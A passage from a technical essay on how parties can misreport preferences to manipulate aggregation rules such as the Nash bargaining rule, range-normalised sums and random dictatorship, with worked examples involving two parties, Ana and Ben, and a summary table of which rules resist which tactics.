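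Other sensible-looking rules have ratios that grow with the number of voters or projects. Under the maximum payment rule, each voter controls an equal share of the budget. The rule gives the most widely approved project the shares of everyone who approves it, removes that project and those voters, and repeats. Suppose three of 20 voters approve projects a and b, eight approve b and c, seven approve only a, and two approve only c. Project b gets 55%, a gets 35% and c gets 10%. If one of the voters who likes only c falsely approves a as well, a ties with b. If a wins the tie-break, it gets 55% and c gets 45%, so the lie makes the voter 4.5 times better off.

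Aziz and colleagues also measured manipulation in simulated elections. In almost every election under the Nash rule, some voter could gain by lying, but never by much, so counting how often the rule can be manipulated would have made it look much worse than it is. They showed that any rule that guarantees average fair share has a ratio of at least 2. Average fair share means that if all members of a group like the same project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the voters.

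Neither measure shows how much a lie hurts the other parties. When Ben claimed that M and X were worse than no agreement, he raised his payoff by 43% under the Nash rule, but Ana lost two thirds of hers.

A designer can reduce the gain from lying by sometimes using a safer rule. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the range-normalised sum and random dictatorship. Ben's lie about M now raises his expected payoff from 0.625 to 0.775, a gain of 0.15 instead of 0.3. However, his honest payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.625. For rules that use rankings, Mennle and Seuken prove that a mixture always does at least as well as the weighted average of its two parts, on both manipulability and the designer's other goal. The first small departure from strategy-proofness therefore brings the largest improvement in the other goal.

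### How much a liar has to know

*It's Not All Black and White* (Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao, 2025) measures how much information a cautious liar needs. A lie is safe if it never leaves the liar worse off than honesty, whatever the reports the liar doesn't know turn out to be. A rule's degree of truthfulness is the smallest number of other parties' reports that, if known, could give someone a lie that is safe and sometimes profitable. If no such lie ever exists, the degree is n, the number of parties.

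In a plurality election with 100 voters, the degree is 51. If voters instead vote against one of five candidates, it is only about 20. In such an election, a few known votes can rule out a candidate, and a voter who would have voted against that candidate can then safely vote against another.

If the agent breaks ties at random, the range-normalised sum has a degree of 0 in Ana and Ben's case, because Ben can safely lower X from 0.1 to 0 without knowing anything about Ana's report. This lie could hurt him only by making S win instead of X. S can at best tie with Y, since S totals at most 1 and Y at least 1. A random draw among the tied options would give Ben an expected utility of more than a third, compared with 0.1 from X. His lie about M is riskier, because if Ana had rated Y at 0, lowering M to 0.5 would have produced a tie between X and M instead of a win for M.

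Hartman and colleagues suggest that a small chance of random dictatorship would eliminate safe lies, because a liar might be drawn as dictator and get the wrong option. This works for plurality voting, where lying means naming a different favourite. The random draw wouldn't stop Ben from lowering X, since he still names Y as his favourite.

A high degree doesn't make a rule good. For example, a rule could use a formula to pick a dictator based on everyone's reports. Its degree would be n − 1, because any lie might make the liar lose the chance to be the dictator. But voters might do better by not taking part, since their reports could make somebody else the dictator.

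### Searching for profitable lies

With four options, a computer can check every report Ben could make. If he rates the options in steps of 0.1, with at least one at 0 and one at 1, he has 1,202 possible reports. Trying each against each of Ana's 1,202 reports requires about 1.4 million comparisons.

This search finds a largest gain of 0.6, but the true largest gain is 0.9. The lie that gains the most works only when Ana's rating of Y is strictly between 0 and 0.1, so a grid with steps of 0.1 misses it. The tester should therefore also test reports on both sides of any point where the choice changes.

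Rounding can also let parties gain by lying. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026) studies vehicles that report a preferred arrival slot instead of an exact time. A vehicle that prefers a time near the boundary between two slots can always gain by reporting the neighbouring slot. For the same reason, an agent that asks for ratings in whole steps should test preferences near the boundaries between steps.

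Larger problems have too many combinations to check them all. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) use samples of the parties' true preferences. For each pair of a true and a false report on a grid, their method averages the gain over the samples, and takes the largest average as its estimate. They prove that with a suitable grid, the estimate is close to the true value for several kinds of auction. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

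Suppose past decisions suggest that Ana always rates X at 1 and S at 0, and that her ratings of M and Y are equally likely to be anywhere in between. Under range normalisation, Ben gets 0.892 on average if he reports honestly. If he instead rates Y at 1 and everything else at 0, Y always wins, because Ana always rates it above 0. His average gain from doing this is only 0.108, although the worst-case gain is 0.9. Balcan and colleagues point out that samples can't measure the worst case, since it may depend on reports that almost never occur.

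Whether a realistic party could find the lie also matters. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters, giving them only limited information about how the others would vote. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably but had little success against instant runoff (the Hare rule), even though a manipulator with full information could gain a lot under it. A tester should therefore run the search both with full information and with only what a party would actually know.

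### Two tactics at once

A rule can resist two tactics separately but fail when a party combines them. Under range normalisation, if Ana only adds a mild decoy worth 0 to her and −0.25 to Ben, M still wins with 1.36, against 1.28 for X. If she only rates M at 0.5 and Y at 0.1, M still wins, with 1.2 against 1.1. If she does both, X wins with 1.28 against 1.26.

The Nash rule has a similar weakness because M is a corner of the frontier, which absorbs small changes.

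| Rule | Ana's first tactic | Her second tactic | Payoffs from either alone | Payoffs from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, range-normalised | Decoy worth −0.25 to Ben | Rating M at 0.5 and Y at 0.1 | 0.6, 0.7 | 1, 0.1 |
| Nash | Fallback of 0.1 | Rating M at 0.55 | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.63, 0.65 |

In *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) note that earlier research on election tampering assumed an attacker uses only one type of attack. They model attackers who can suppress some voters, attract others and add a spoiler candidate at the same time. For several voting systems, they give algorithms that efficiently find the best combination, so the complexity of combined attacks isn't a reliable defence.

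### When one fix creates another weakness

A designer who worries that Ana and Ben will argue about their fallbacks might set each party's threat point at its worst option on the menu. *Relative Nash welfarism* (Sprumont, 2017) gives axioms for a rule that does this, ranking lotteries by the product of the parties' utility gains over their worst options. One axiom requires that adding an option not change the ranking if every party likes it at least as much as the option it originally found worst. The axiom gives no protection when some party likes the new option less than that.

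Ana can then propose D, which is worth 0 to her and −1 to Ben. D had no effect on the Nash rule when S was the threat point, but now it lowers Ben's threat point to −1. On the line from M to X, the rule maximises

u × (1.6 − 1.5u + 1)

where u is Ana's utility. The maximum is at u = 0.867, where Ben gets 0.3. If D were worth −1.4 to Ben, Ana would get X for certain. Cancelling Ben's lease would have required a real action if talks failed, but here Ana only has to add a line to a list. Ben can reply with an option worth −1 to Ana and 0 to him, which brings back M. Both parties therefore have a reason to fill the menu with disasters. The online essay *intertheoretic utility comparison* raises a related worry about range normalisation, that giving weight to the worst possible outcome may invite extortion.

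Once the menu is frozen, the parties will instead dispute the reference set and its probabilities. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that variance normalisation requires a probability distribution over the available actions. Each party gains by arguing that the other's favourite is a likely outcome. If Ana persuades the agent to give Y and S a probability of 40% each, and X and M 10% each, her weight rises to 1.53 times Ben's and X wins. If Ben persuades it to give X and S 40% each, and M and Y 10% each, her weight falls to 0.72 times his and Y wins.

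Dropping the threat point from the rule gives parties a reason to threaten to leave. Suppose the agent maximises the range-normalised sum among lotteries that give each party at least the value of its fallback. If Ana claims a fallback worth 0.95 and the agent believes her, it chooses a lottery between M and X that gives her exactly 0.95 and leaves Ben with 0.175. The agent therefore has to check claims about fallbacks, even though its sum doesn't use them.

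### Which rules resist which tactics

The table below covers one tactic at a time. "Safe" means the tactic can't benefit a party under the stated condition, and "open" means it sometimes can. The scale column assumes a party rescales all its utilities together, including the one for its threat point. "Nobody can leave" means parties have to accept the agent's choice.

| Rule | Decoy | Clone | Scale | Shape | Threat point |
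|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | Safe: the menu doesn't affect weights | Safe: copies don't affect weights | Open unless reports have a cap | Open | Safe if nobody can leave |
| Range | Open if it extends a party's range; safe with a fixed reference set | Safe: a copy can't extend a range | Safe | Open, even to a party that knows no other reports | Safe if S doesn't set the ranges and nobody can leave |
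| Mean-max | Open if it changes the averages enough; fixed probabilities weaken it | Open unless copies share one probability | Safe | Open, for example by praising options that can't win | Safe if S doesn't affect the averages and nobody can leave |
| Variance | Open if it changes the variances enough; fixed probabilities weaken it | Open unless copies share one probability | Safe | Safe on average in a large group if each party thinks the others' reports could point in any direction; otherwise open | Safe if S doesn't affect the variances and nobody can leave |
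| Random-dictator normalisation | Safe unless it becomes a party's favourite | Safe: copies don't change the draw's value | Safe | Open, for example by naming a false favourite | Safe if nobody can leave |
| Nash | Safe if the threat point doesn't depend on the menu | Safe: copies add no new agreements | Safe | Open, but lying can at most double a party's gain if nobody may rate an option below the threat point | Open unless the agent can check fallbacks and reject threats |
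| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Open if it raises a party's best acceptable outcome | Safe: copies add no new agreements | Safe | Open, most of all if parties may rate options below the threat point | Open unless the agent can check fallbacks and reject threats |
| Random dictatorship | Safe: only a party's favourite can win | Safe: copies don't change anyone's odds | Safe | Safe | Safe if nobody can leave |
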